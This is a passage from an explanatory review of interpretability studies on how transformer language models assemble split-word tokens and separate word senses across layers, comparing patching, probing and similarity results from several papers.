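Busigin and Pinter then built pairs of one successful and one failed split that share a fragment, such as "po|or" and "err|or". The final token is the same in both, so the difference in outcome must come from the earlier position, and only attention can carry it. They copied the output of a single component at "or" from the successful run into the failed one, and measured how far the final vector moved towards "poor". Copying the second layer's attention output raised the similarity to "poor" from 0.44 to 0.69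 on average across such pairs. The similarity in the successful run was 0.91, so this closed 53% of the gap. Copying any component before that point had no effect, and no component at a later layer closed nearly as much. Copying the attention output from an unrelated word closed only 8%.

"Fo|lder" (0.94) and "fo|od" (0.51) share the first fragment, so attention reads the same "fo" in both cases. The second layer's attention outputs are nearly identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95. Patching them closed 1% of the gap, while patching the second layer's MLP output closed 53%. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention carries a signal about the first fragment to the last position, where the MLP combines it with the fragment already there.

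The evidence is stronger for attention's role than for the MLP's. "Lder" and "od" are different tokens, so an MLP output copied from the "folder" run contains information about "lder" itself as well as anything the MLP computed from the combination. Some of the 53% could come from token identity alone. But a separate test supports the MLP's importance. Deleting the second layer's MLP output at the last fragment lowered canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78, deleting the first layer's had a similar effect, and deletions beyond the fourth layer had little effect.

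The signal from attention comes largely from three of the second layer's 32 heads. Patching one closes 17% of the gap and patching the other two together closes 7%, but patching all three closes 39%, more than the sum of the separate effects. The vectors these heads write point only slightly towards the embedding of the intact word. Their mean cosine with it is 0.053, compared with a typical magnitude of about 0.016 for two random vectors of the same length (4,096 numbers). Attention therefore adds a small contribution that depends on the first fragment, rather than a complete representation of the word.

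Kaplan and colleagues describe the MLP's next step as retrieving a stored word from an "inner lexicon", but Busigin and Pinter disagree. They multiplied the MLP's output by factors between 0 and 4 and found that canonicity rises to its maximum at the normal strength and then declines, with no jump. They take this to rule out a lookup that either finds the word or doesn't. However, if the smooth curve is an average over many words, sharp jumps at different strengths for different words would produce the same shape. Both groups agree that attention brings information in and an MLP combines it, which matters more for word senses than the disagreement.

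### Longer words and other models

Words with more fragments take more layers to assemble, but not many more. Busigin and Pinter patched the whole residual stream at the last fragment, one layer at a time, and recorded the first layer at which this closed 80% of the gap. For pairs that differ only in the first fragment, that layer was the third in Llama 2 for words of two fragments and the seventh for words of six. Going from two fragments to three added about three layers, and each further fragment added less than one.

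The middle fragments help pass the signal along. When Busigin and Pinter corrupted the vector at one middle fragment of a successful split, canonicity at the end fell, and it fell most within a window of two or three layers. This window came about one layer later for each position further along the word. Corrupting all the middle fragments together lowered canonicity by up to 9% in three-fragment words and 21% in five-fragment words. In the five-fragment words, this loss was 1.6 times the sum of the individual losses, so the other middle fragments partly compensate when only one is corrupted.

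Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in all twelve models they tested, at different depths. The depth correlated with how a model represents position. GPT-Neo and OPT use learned position vectors, as GPT-2 does. Pythia, Llama, Gemma and GPT-J use rotary encoding, which rotates the vectors a head compares by an angle proportional to their position, so that the comparison depends on the distance between them. BLOOM uses ALiBi, which lowers a position's attention score in proportion to its distance. Busigin and Pinter summarise the depth as 1 to 5 layers under rotary encoding and 5 to 10 under learned positions. They number layers from 0, so the table gives ordinals instead.

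| Model | Position encoding | Layers in the model | 80% of gap closed, two fragments | 80% of gap closed, four fragments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J 6B | Rotary | 28 | 2nd | 6th |
| Llama 2 7B | Rotary | 32 | 3rd | 6th |
| Gemma 2 2B | Rotary | 26 | 3rd | 6th |
| Pythia 410M | Rotary | 24 | 4th | 7th |
| Pythia 1B | Rotary | 16 | 4th | 7th |
| Pythia 6.9B | Rotary | 32 | 4th | 7th |
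| BLOOM 7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | 6th | 18th |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | Learned | 24 | 6th | 12th |
| OPT 1.3B | Learned | 24 | 8th | 12th |
| GPT-2 Large | Learned | 36 | 8th | 16th |
| GPT-2 XL | Learned | 48 | 8th | 18th |
| OPT 6.7B | Learned | 32 | 11th | 15th |

Size, width, training data and tokenizer don't divide the models in the same way. GPT-J and GPT-Neo have the same tokenizer and training data, but GPT-J needs two layers and GPT-Neo six. GPT-J is also more than four times larger, and nobody in this study trained one model twice with different encodings, so the cause is uncertain. Busigin and Pinter guess, but did not test, that a head with access to relative distance can pick out the previous token in one step, whereas a head with learned positions has to work out the distance first.

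Kamoda and colleagues' results make the guess harder to accept as it stands, because the first layer of the smallest GPT-2 already favours nearby tokens. But in GPT-2 Large and XL, patching the residual stream after the second layer closes only 2.3% of the gap. If the first layer of these larger models also favours nearby tokens, attending to the right fragment early is not enough to assemble the word early.

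The slower group is not always slower relative to network depth. The eighth layer of GPT-2 XL is 17% of the way through the network, while the fourth layer of Pythia 1B is 25% of the way through. For words split into four fragments, GPT-Neo and OPT 1.3B need half their layers and BLOOM needs 60%, so "the first few layers" describes only short words in these models.

### Early layers and nearby text

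In *Fact Finding*, a series of posts on how language models recall facts, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) found that early layers seemed to build a representation of a name like "Michael Jordan" at its last token, and that text before the name made little difference to it. If early layers mostly process neighbouring tokens, a cue right next to an ambiguous word should reach it sooner than one several sentences back.

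In the fifth post of the series, the Google DeepMind team tested whether this holds for text in general. They ran a model on long passages, ran it again on only the last few tokens of each, and compared the vectors at the final token. Before comparing them, they subtracted the average vector, because a component common to all tokens would make all the vectors look similar. When they kept five tokens, the two vectors were very similar in the early layers, and the similarity fell gradually over about the first ten layers before levelling off. When they kept only the final token, the similarity was much lower even after the first layer, so the early layers are using the neighbouring tokens.

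The similarity was never complete, and the team calls the pattern a "soft specialisation". It also varied by type of token. After the first layer, with only the last ten tokens kept, the missing text affected punctuation most and had a noticeable effect on common words such as "the" and "which". Other tokens made up of letters, which would include "lamb" and "bank", hardly changed. At that depth, a cue more than ten tokens back has had little effect on words like these, although a closer one could have.

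GPT-2 is a partial exception. The blog post *positional kernels of attention heads* studies six of the twelve heads in GPT-2's first layer, whose attention falls off with distance in nearly the same way. Their combined output is therefore close to a single weighted average of the preceding text, which the post uses to identify neurons that respond to broad properties of the context. These heads reach back around fifty tokens, so "fishing" could influence "bank" from a sentence away in the first layer, but only as one contribution to an average, with little information about which word it modified.

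Zhao, Dufter and colleagues (2020) come closest to measuring sense directly in *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing*. They trained classifiers on BERT's vectors to tell which of 34 broad categories a word belongs to in its sentence, such as whether "Apple" is an organisation or a food. The biggest gain from one layer to the next was 4 points of F1, between what they call layers 0 and 1. These are apparently BERT's first and second layers, because their layer 0 already does better than BERT's raw embeddings, which they credit partly to attention.

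They also varied how many words around the target BERT could read. Most of the improvement came from the first two to four words on each side. In "The Azande speak Zande", the classifier failed to identify "Zande" as a language when BERT had no context, but succeeded with two words on either side, which include "speak". This fits the second view well, but some of the early gain may come from assembling names rather than using context to choose between meanings. Many of the labelled words are names that BERT splits into several pieces, and Zhao and colleagues averaged the vectors of the pieces.

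### Does assembling a word settle its sense?

Canonicity measures how closely the vector a model builds from a split word matches the vector of the same word as a single token. If a tokenizer cut "bank" into "ba" and "nk" and a model fused them perfectly, the result would match the one-token "bank", which can still mean a riverbank or a financial institution. Busigin and Pinter's main experiments use words without a surrounding sentence, so a perfect score there shows that the model has recovered the right word, but not which sense is meant.

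Many ambiguous words don't need this step. Common tokenizers keep frequent words whole, as Kaplan and colleagues point out, and words like "bank" and "die" are frequent. The first few layers have no fragments to combine for these words, so the evidence from split words applies to them only by analogy.

Detokenization also depends very little on the wider context, whereas choosing a sense depends on it entirely. Kaplan and colleagues gave the model 100 tokens of preceding text in their main tests. Without that text, recovery rates were slightly lower but the overall trends were the same. Busigin and Pinter found a direction in Llama 2's vectors, after the third layer, that separates successful splits from failed ones. On a scale from 0.5 to 1, it scored 0.94 on isolated words, which they used to fit it, and 0.91 on new words in Wikipedia sentences. In deeper layers it worked much less well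 on words in sentences, which they attribute to the accumulating context. So the surrounding sentence has apparently not changed the vector much at the depth where two fragments have mostly become a word.

Busigin and Pinter's control is the most direct evidence against equating the two processes. They made 1,000 two-word sequences that share the last word, such as "the cat" and "a cat", and applied the patch that had worked well on "po|or" and "err|or". Because these sequences have no one-token form, Busigin and Pinter scored both kinds of pair by closeness to the final vector of the run they copied from. Patching the second layer's attention closed 50.8% of the gap for split words and 6.2% for ordinary word pairs.

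Busigin and Pinter's control shows that heavy reliance on second-layer attention is particular to split words, but it doesn't measure how much of a word's sense that layer supplies, because they did not run the patch on ambiguous nouns. If 6.2% also held for "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", nearly all of the difference between the two would depend on something other than the second layer's attention at "lamb", such as heads in later layers that attend to the adjective directly. But a cue that selects a sense might have a larger effect than "the" or "a", since neither article changes what "cat" means.

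Some of the findings plausibly carry over to word senses. Information from "marinated" has to reach "lamb" through attention, as information from fragments does, and when Rivière and Trott removed the cue-attending heads they had found in two small Pythia models, disambiguation got worse. Sense separation also peaks early in Llama 3, as the second view predicts. If cues travel through the same kind of head as fragments, models with learned positions should also separate senses later than models with rotary encoding. That prediction could fail, because a cue can be at any distance from the word, while a fragment is always next to the rest of it.

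Assembling a word and choosing its sense are closest to being one process in fixed phrases. "Security" means something different after "social" than in most other places, and Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in Pythia's early layers that respond to that combination. Likewise, "Michael" before "Jackson" determines which Jackson is meant. A model that has stored "river bank" as a unit could settle the sense of "bank" in the same few layers. A model is much less likely to have stored "marinated lamb", so it presumably has to combine the meanings of the two words.

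When the cue is the general setting rather than a neighbouring word, the evidence points to later layers. The word "return" is a command in many programming languages, but Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the seventh of Pythia 1B's sixteen layers that responds to it only in Go code. Most of the clear examples they found of neurons for a language or type of document were also in the middle layers, and they suggest that one use of such neurons is to disambiguate tokens.

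Zhao and colleagues' results for BERT show that most of the gain in accuracy may come after an early jump. Accuracy in their test kept rising with depth and levelled off only in the top two layers. The first layer scored slightly lower than a simple average of the word embeddings in the sentence, and the last layer scored 16 points higher than that average. Accuracy therefore rose by at least 16 points from the first layer to the last, and the step from the first layer to the second accounts for 4 of those points, or about a quarter.

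## Third view: sense is built up gradually across the network

The first evidence for the gradual view came in 2019, when researchers began to test BERT for word senses one layer at a time. Later work on more models also found that sense information increases across the layers, but much of the increase comes in the first quarter of them, and it usually stops or reverses before the last layer.

### Accuracy by layer in BERT

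Coenen and colleagues plotted the clusters for "die" with an interactive tool. For any word, the tool fetched 1,000 sentences containing that word from the introductions of Wikipedia articles, took BERT's vector for the word in each sentence at a layer the user chose, and projected the vectors into two dimensions. Within one of the clusters for "die", the sentences were ordered by the number of people dying.

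A map of one layer can't show where the clusters came from, but Coenen and colleagues also ran their nearest-average classifier on every layer of BERT-base. Its F1 score rose with each layer, reaching 71.1 at the top.

Part of that climb may come from existing sense information becoming easier to read. Coenen and colleagues trained a linear transformation to bring vectors of the same sense together and push different senses apart, then ran the classifier again on the transformed vectors. This raised the score only from 71.1 to 71.5 at the last layer, but it helped much more at earlier layers. The earlier layers therefore held sense information that a plain cosine comparison partly missed.

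The transformation also worked in far fewer dimensions. Reducing BERT's vectors from 768 dimensions to 128 left last-layer accuracy unchanged at about 71.2, while a random reduction to the same size scored 69.6. With only 16 dimensions, accuracy was still 65.3. If sense occupies a small part of the vector, most of the change in a word's vector between contexts is unrelated to sense, and raw distances between whole vectors will include that change.

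Their last experiment gave BERT misleading context. They took 25,096 pairs of sentences that use the same word in different senses, such as "went" in a sentence about going to London and in one about going prone, and joined each pair with "and". At every layer, the word's vector was closer to the wrong sense, relative to the right one, in the joined sentence than in the original sentence alone. At the last layer, the share of words nearer to the wrong sense rose from 2.43% to 8.23%. Adding a random sentence had no such effect. BERT is evidently influenced by cues from the neighbouring clause whether or not they apply. Although the effect appears at every layer, every layer doesn't necessarily add to it, since whatever the first few layers wrote would still be in the residual stream at the top.

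### Changing with context is not the same as separating senses

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations*, measured more broadly how much a word's vector changes from one context to another, whatever its sense. The measure, called self-similarity, is the average cosine similarity between a word's occurrences at a given layer, minus the average for randomly chosen words at that layer. If three occurrences of "dog" have pairwise similarities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and random words average 0.5, the self-similarity of "dog" is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. Lower values mean that context has changed the vectors more.

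Ethayarajh applied this to BERT-base, GPT-2 and ELMo, an older network with two recurrent layers instead of a transformer. In all three, self-similarity fell with depth, almost monotonically according to a Stanford AI Lab post on the results. GPT-2's last layer scored as almost maximally context-specific, but that was almost inevitable, because two random words in that layer already have a cosine similarity close to 1 and subtracting it leaves almost nothing.

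This gradual change over the whole network is weak evidence for the third view, because "the", "of" and "to" have among the lowest self-similarity of all words, and they are not ambiguous in the way "bank" is. Ethayarajh concludes that the variety of contexts a word appears in drives the variation more than the number of its senses does, and that these models don't simply give each word one of a fixed set of sense vectors. So self-similarity would keep falling even if a model determined the sense of "bank" by the third layer and used the later layers for other things, such as predicting the next word.

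### Where the climb levels off

Loureiro, Jorge and Camacho-Collados (2022), in *LMMS Reloaded*, ran a sense test on every layer of 14 models from four families. These are BERT and three successors, XLNet, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which differ from it mainly in their training. For each layer, they built a nearest-average classifier from SemCor and used it to label 14,645 words in a second collection of text. They kept only test sentences whose senses all occur in SemCor, so no word needed a default label. The table gives F1 scores for four models with 24 layers each.

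| Model | Input embedding | 1st layer | 6th layer | Best layer | Last layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-large | 53 | 58 | 68 | 75 (23rd) | 72 |
| RoBERTa-large | 53 | 57 | 71 | 75 (15th) | 71 |
| XLNet-large | 51 | 57 | 71 | 73 (8th) | 68 |
| ALBERT-XL | 54 | 65 | 70 | 71 (12th) | 64 |

The input embeddings can't use the context, so their scores of 51 to 54 presumably reflect words with few candidate senses and differences in word form. (If "squares" is mostly a noun in SemCor, the plural alone is a clue.) BERT-large gains 22 points between the input embeddings and its best layer, 15 in the first six layers and 7 over the next seventeen. The other three models make even more of their total gain early, between 80% and 95% of it in the first quarter of the network.

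BERT-large is therefore the only one of the four models that looks much like the gradual view, and even there the slow part of the rise is smaller than the fast part. Most of this table could reasonably support the second view. But the first quarter of these models is six layers, and the scores rise at nearly every one of them, whereas Llama 2 assembles a two-fragment word in only one or two layers.

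The other pattern is a drop at the last layer, which was not the best in any of the 14 models. In five of the six BERT models, the second-to-last layer was best. This disagrees only slightly with the unbroken rise that Coenen and colleagues reported. On the same test suite, Loureiro and colleagues scored one version of BERT-base at 72.9 on the second-to-last layer and 72.1 on the last, and another version at 73.5 on both.

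Loureiro and colleagues say that the cause of the unevenness "remains elusive". They examined the sentence "The square was absolutely crowded" in the largest ALBERT model. The vector for "square" was most clearly closer to the public-square sense than to the shape or the arithmetic operation in the middle layers. The pattern in the final layers looked more like that in the first ones. They also scored how tightly 20 ambiguous words cluster by sense, where 0 means overlapping clusters and 1 means perfectly separate ones. BERT-large went from 0.156 at the first layer to 0.384 in the middle and 0.369 at the end, and XLNet-large went from 0.064 to 0.167 and back to 0.049. RoBERTa-large was the exception, with a score that was still rising at the end, from 0.180 to 0.210.

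ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, so its 24 layers are one function applied 24 times. Its scores still climb, level off and fall across the layers, so a curve with that shape doesn't require some layers to have learned disambiguation and others something else.

How early the improvement levels off also depends on how hard the senses are to tell apart. *Untangling homonym representations in BERT, Part 2*, a 2021 blog post, compares noun and verb uses of "pack" in film and television subtitles. A trained classifier could not distinguish the two uses using BERT's input vectors, but it separated them almost perfectly after the first layer. A stricter measure, which compares distances within and between the two uses without any training, improved over the first few layers and then stayed level. The results were similar for "stalk", "stem", "box" and "cuff".

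Telling nouns from verbs is an easy case, however. For "pack", a classifier given only the fixed input vectors of the word and its two neighbours was perfect, so the first layer only had to bring in the adjacent words. The post leaves finer distinctions for later, such as the two senses of "stem" in problems that stem from childhood and attempts to stem a flow of goods, where both uses are verbs.

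### Distances that peak in the middle

*LMMS Reloaded* compared only models that read in both directions. Scott and colleagues studied three left-to-right models: GPT-2 Small (12 layers, 117 million parameters), Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) and Qwen2.5-32B (64 layers). They used homonyms and what they call concept-drift polysemes, words that have acquired a newer related sense, such as "mouse" for the computer device. Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted the sentences and the researchers edited them. For each model, they discarded the pairs that it did not treat differently, which left 156 to 167 homonym pairs and 86 to 94 polyseme pairs.

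In their first experiment, they measured the cosine distance between the ambiguous word's vectors in the two contexts after each layer. They also used the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to an intermediate vector, as if the network ended there, to get a next-word prediction. They grouped the layers into early, middle and late, which for GPT-2 are the first four layers, the next five and the last three.

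| Cosine distance between two contexts | Early | Middle | Late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small, homonyms (mean) | 0.069 | 0.215 | 0.167 |
| GPT-2 Small, polysemes (mean) | 0.064 | 0.188 | 0.153 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, homonyms (median) | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, homonyms (median) | 0.483 | 0.546 | 0.482 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, reordered sentences (median) | 0.113 | 0.223 | 0.190 |

In all three models, the two vectors are furthest apart in the middle layers and then move partly back together. Scott and colleagues interpret this as a pattern common to models of different sizes and designs. The results for homonyms and polysemes are nearly the same.

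The bottom row weakens the case for this view in Llama. It shows their control with reordered sentences, in which the word keeps its sense. The distance in this control also peaks in the middle layers, at about twice its early value. Subtracting it from the homonym row leaves 0.370 in the early layers, 0.323 in the middle and 0.292 in the late layers. By this estimate, sense separation in Llama is greatest in the first seven layers and then declines, which fits the second view better than the third. The estimate is rough, because it subtracts medians and because reordered sentences share more words than two ordinary uses of the same sense would. There is no such control for GPT-2 or Qwen. GPT-2's distance triples between the early and middle layers, so ordinary contextual drift like Llama's would probably not explain the whole increase.

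In a few of the sentence pairs, the cue comes only after the ambiguous word, so the distance at that word is exactly zero. The supplement lists "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs", and "The crane waded through the shallow water" and "The crane lifted the steel beam". These pairs still passed the check that the model's predictions differ, so that check must have used predictions from later in the sentence. Such pairs are rare in the list and would lower the averages only slightly. Pairs with a weak cue before the word, like the "bank" pair discussed earlier, are more common.

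The predictions keep diverging while the vectors come back together. KL divergence measures this difference between predictions, and it is zero when they match and grows as they differ. It sums P × ln(P/Q) over every possible next token, where P and Q are the probabilities that the two contexts give that token. In GPT-2, it rises from 2.08 in the early layers to 10.70 in the middle layers and 16.45 in the late layers.

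A KL divergence of 16 means that the tokens one context favours are typically around ten million times less likely in the other, which seems too much for the word after "bank". One possible reason is vector length, which can change KL divergence without changing cosine distance. Suppose there are only two possible next words, with raw scores of (2, 1) in one context and (1, 2) in the other. The cosine distance between the scores is 0.2 and the KL divergence is 0.46. If every score is five times larger, the cosine distance is still 0.2, but the KL divergence is 4.93.

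Vectors in the residual stream tend to get longer with depth because every layer adds to them. All three models normalise the vector before their own output step, which removes most of that effect, but the paper describes multiplying the intermediate vector directly by the output matrix. If the analysis left out the normalisation, part of the steady rise in divergence reflects longer vectors rather than word senses. The late predictions surely differ, since Scott and colleagues selected the pairs for that, but it is much less certain how smoothly the difference builds up.

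### Swapping the vector at "bank"

Scott and colleagues' second experiment uses activation patching, which requires sentence pairs whose tokens line up position by position. The main text's example, a pair about going to the bank for money and for fishing, could not work because the vectors at "bank" are identical in both sentences.

The supplement does not list that pair among the patching sentences. Its "bank" pair is "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money", which has the cue before the word and was kept for both GPT-2 and Llama. One listed pair does have identical text up to the ambiguous word ("Please follow me to the conference room" and "Please follow my account on Twitter"), but it failed the selection check for all three models. The printed example therefore looks like an error in the text that did not affect the experiment.

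According to the methods section, the researchers patched the position of the ambiguous word. They then counted how many of the model's ten likeliest next tokens matched those of the run they copied from. For homonyms, the average overlap was:

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | 34% | 79% | 97% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28% | 73% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 23% | 66% | 95% |

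The late figures are close to guaranteed. After the last layer, only the output step remains, and it works on each position separately. Replacing the vector at "bank" then completely replaces the prediction after "bank" but cannot affect the prediction after "water". To get 97% from a late patch, the researchers must have read the predictions at "bank" itself, where a patch after the twelfth and last layer of GPT-2 has to give 100%. Scott and colleagues present the late result as causal evidence that these vectors determine the output despite being closer together. The vectors do determine it, but the same would be true in any left-to-right transformer on any pair of sentences.

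Patching the early layers probably had almost no effect. Pairs were selected only if they shared fewer than 40% of their top predictions before patching, so an overlap of 34% may be mostly what the two contexts already had in common. The paper's second measure supports this. It divides the KL divergence between the patched and original predictions by the KL divergence between the patched and source predictions. In GPT-2's early layers the ratio was 0.11 to 0.14, so the patched prediction was still about eight times closer to the original. In the middle layers the ratio was 22 to 25, so the patched prediction was much closer to the source's.

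Later heads at "bank" can still attend to "steep" and add river information again, so the experiment's weak result doesn't show that GPT-2 takes more than four layers to work out the sense of "bank". A model that had settled the sense by the second layer could give the same result as one that had not used "steep" by the fourth.

To tell these cases apart, a researcher could block attention from "bank" to the earlier words in every layer after a chosen one and check whether the prediction stays the same. If it does when attention is blocked after the second layer, the sense was already there. The patching result does rule out one strong form of the second view, in which the early layers fix the sense and later heads never attend to the cue again. If that were true, an early patch would have changed the prediction to match the patched-in sense.

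The results for the middle layers are the most informative. When the vector at "bank" is patched in GPT-2's fifth to ninth layers, the top prediction follows the patch about four-fifths of the time, although at least three later layers could attend to the cue again. By then, most of the information that determines the next word is in that vector, and much of it was evidently absent or not yet firmly in place after the first four layers.

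However, the next word depends on grammar as well as sense. Of the first ten homonyms in the supplement's alphabetical list that all three models kept, eight are a noun in one sentence and a verb or auxiliary in the other, such as "The big brown bear catches salmon well" and "She could not bear the heavy weight". Grammar alone would change the predictions after "bear". The selection rule required clearly different predictions, so it probably favoured such pairs, and several pairs of noun senses, such as those for "bat", "ring" and "trunk", did not pass for any model. The curve therefore shows how a model's grammatical reading of a word builds up at least as much as how it chooses between two noun senses, such as those of "bank".

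### Merging words into one vector

A different kind of intervention, constituent-aware pooling, tests whether a model has combined several tokens into one unit by a given layer. In *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026) replace all the vectors for a word or phrase with a single vector and run the remaining layers on the shortened sequence. If the model already treats the word or phrase as a unit at that layer, merging its vectors should do little harm.

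They tested this on models from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3 8B with three tasks: naming a word from its definition, giving a synonym, and giving a more general term. They counted only questions that the model answered correctly without the intervention. The table shows how many percentage points each model's accuracy on the definition task fell when they averaged the fragments of each word.

| Model | First 1% of depth | 25% | 75% | Last layer |
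| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Large | 9.2 | 4.9 | 2.6 | 0.1 |
| Qwen 3B | 12.3 | 8.6 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.0 | 5.9 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 2B | 23.5 | 16.2 | 31.0 | 10.6 |

Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that composition is distributed over the depth of the network rather than localised to particular layers. They also call it "not a purely incremental process", because in many cases, such as Gemma's row, accuracy falls, partly recovers and falls again as the merging moves to higher layers. This pattern doesn't fit well with the simplest version of the gradual view, in which each layer adds a little to the meaning. They suggest that training rewards a model for keeping tokens separate early on and integrating them later, but they base this on information theory and did not test it by training models differently.

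The results are also consistent with sense being built in a less distributed way. In Llama 3 8B, the loss falls from 25 points to 6 within the first quarter of the network and changes little after that, roughly as expected if detokenization happens in the early layers. The losses also depend heavily on how the researchers merge the vectors. When they kept only the vector at the word's last token, Llama 3 8B lost 95 points at a quarter of its depth, and 60 points even at three-quarters. This is hard to reconcile with the evidence that the last token comes to represent the whole word, and it is also odd that averaging the same vector with its neighbours does so much better.

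Merging is also a crude change to the network's input, so some of the lost accuracy may have nothing to do with meaning. To check, the researchers merged random groups of tokens instead of words. In GPT-2 Large fine-tuned on the task, accuracy after merging at a quarter of the depth was 92% for words and 37% for random groups. Rescaling the merged vectors to their original norm made little difference in most cases. Repeating the merged vector to preserve the length of the sequence was far worse, at 10%. The comparison with random groups shows that words are better units to merge than arbitrary ones, but not how much of the remaining loss occurs because the model hasn't finished combining the tokens.

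None of the three tasks requires a model to choose between two senses of a word. The results are relevant to "marinated lamb" only if a model moves information from "marinated" to "lamb" much as it joins the pieces of a word or phrase. Busigin and Pinter's control with ordinary word pairs suggests that these two processes differ.

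## Whether the depth depends on the model, the word, the context and the measure

All three views are easier to defend if transformers separate word senses at roughly the same depth. Ma and colleagues compared 21 models, with about 100 million to 8 billion parameters, and found no depth that was best for all. Some of that variation comes from the models and the words, and some from how researchers measure separation.

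### A disambiguation score for 21 models

Ma and colleagues took 100 English and 100 Chinese homonyms and used a language model (GPT-4o for English, ChatGLM4 for Chinese) to write ten sentences for each of two senses per word. Linguists checked most of the English sentences and all the Chinese ones. Ma and colleagues then ran the sentences through models from four families: BERT and its relatives, which process text in both directions, and GPT-2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which process it left to right.

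Their disambiguation score, or D-score, uses the angle between two vectors instead of the cosine, because equal changes in cosine are not equal changes in angle. When the cosine falls from 1.0 to 0.9, the angle grows by 26 degrees, but when it falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the angle grows by only 6 degrees.

angular similarity = 90 − angle between the two vectors, in degrees

They average this over pairs of sentences that use the word in the same sense, and separately over pairs that use it in different senses. They then subtract a baseline from each average. The baseline is the average similarity of randomly chosen other words from the same sentences.

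D-score = (same-sense similarity − same-sense baseline) − (cross-sense similarity − cross-sense baseline)

Suppose two uses of "bank" about money have a cosine of 0.8. The angle between them is 36.9 degrees, and their similarity is 90 minus that angle, or 53.1. A money use and a river use have a cosine of 0.6, so their similarity is 36.9. Random words have an average similarity of 12 when they come from sentences using the same sense and 10 when they come from sentences using different senses, because sentences on one topic resemble each other more. The D-score is (53.1 − 12) − (36.9 − 10) = 14.2. A score of zero would mean that, after subtracting the random-word averages, uses of different senses are as similar as uses of the same sense.

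The table shows the layer with the highest average D-score for some of the models, with the score in brackets.

| Model | Layers | Best layer, English | Best layer, Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-base (separate English and Chinese versions) | 12 | 7th (18.50) | 12th (9.63) |
| RoBERTa-large | 24 | 21st (13.04) | 15th (1.03) |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 24 | 12th (25.32) | 15th (6.79) |
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 9th (9.57) | 6th (1.93) |
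| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 48th (15.83) | 29th (2.53) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6th (16.86) | 23rd (6.66) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 6th (16.87) | 24th (6.65) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 8th (13.99) | 10th (6.89) |

In English, Llama looks like the second view and GPT-2 XL like the third. This contrast fits the earlier guess that models with learned positions settle senses later than models with rotary encoding, although the two families differ in many other ways. Within the Llama family, the peak stays at about the same layer as the networks get deeper, moving only from the fourth of 16 layers in the smallest model to the sixth of 32 in the largest.

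The best layer is a crude summary of a curve, however. Ma and colleagues show that the D-score changes significantly with depth in every model, but they report no test of whether the best layer beats its neighbours. In Chinese, the GPT-2 curves are almost flat, so the position of their peaks means little. The paper describes the Llama curves in Chinese as peaking in the lower to middle layers and then declining to a plateau, yet its table puts the best layers at 75% of the depth or beyond. The plateau is presumably close enough to the early peak for a small bump to exceed it. GPT-2 XL peaks in its last layer, but the standard software applies an extra normalisation step to that layer's vector and not to those from lower layers, so the final point on the curve is not quite the same quantity as the others.

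### Homonyms that change part of speech

Half of the homonyms have two senses with the same part of speech, like the two nouns "bank". The other half have senses with different parts of speech, like "fly" the insect and "fly" the action. The models separated the different-part-of-speech homonyms better at nearly every layer. (The paper's conclusion states the opposite, but its analysis is clear and the conclusion looks like a slip.)

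In many of the models, this advantage is most reliable at an earlier layer than the one where the overall D-score peaks. In Llama-3.1-8B it is clearest at the third layer, while the D-score peaks at the sixth. In RoBERTa-large it is clearest at the fifth, while the D-score peaks at the twenty-first. In GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 XL the two layers are the same. Ma and colleagues suggest that models use part of speech in the lower layers and add other information higher up. This agrees with the finding that BERT can distinguish "pack" the noun from "pack" the verb after one layer. If they are right, disambiguation will appear earlier in an experiment that uses many noun–verb pairs than in one that uses words like "bank".

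They also contrast the result with studies of people, whose brains respond more strongly to homonyms that differ in part of speech. But neural effort and the distance between vectors are different quantities, so the findings may not conflict. People could work harder on such words and still end up with more distinct meanings.

### How much the left-to-right models miss

Ma and colleagues conclude that bidirectional models represent homonyms better than much larger left-to-right models. They base this on DeBERTa-v3-large, which has 434 million parameters and scored 25.32 in English, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 16.87. But RoBERTa and its multilingual version XLM-RoBERTa also read in both directions, and they scored between 7.82 and 13.04 in English, below every Llama and Qwen model, so reading in both directions is evidently not enough for a high score.

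It should help, though, if many of the cues come after the word. The paper prints its English sentences for only one homonym, "lean". In nine of the ten sentences where "lean" is a verb, "to" or "would" comes shortly before it. When it is an adjective, it mostly follows words like "his", "her", "was" or "the". A left-to-right model can therefore tell the two uses apart by grammar alone. The words that indicate the meaning don't always come before "lean". A marathon runner or a greyhound appears before it in two of the sentences, but in the sentences about lean wolves and a lean boxer, the only word before it is "The".

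For a left-to-right model, those last two sentences are identical up to "lean", so the vectors there are identical at every layer and count as a perfectly matched same-sense pair. Ten sentences make 45 pairs, so one such pair would raise the same-sense average by less than a degree in the "bank" example. Words like "bank" are a larger concern, because the grammar doesn't indicate the sense and a left-to-right model depends on the sentence having already introduced the topic. That could explain some of the part-of-speech effect in GPT-2 and Llama, but not in BERT, which also shows the effect.

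Liu, Kong and colleagues (2024) tested directly how much the missing words matter in *Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them*. They used the Word-in-Context benchmark, where the task is to decide whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. Guessing scores 50% and people score about 80%. Liu and colleagues counted the meanings as the same if the cosine between the word's two vectors was above a threshold. They set the threshold for each layer on 638 sentence pairs and tested it on 1,400 others.

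| Accuracy at each model's best layer (%) | All words | Nouns | Verbs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 | 63.6 | 66.8 | 58.7 |
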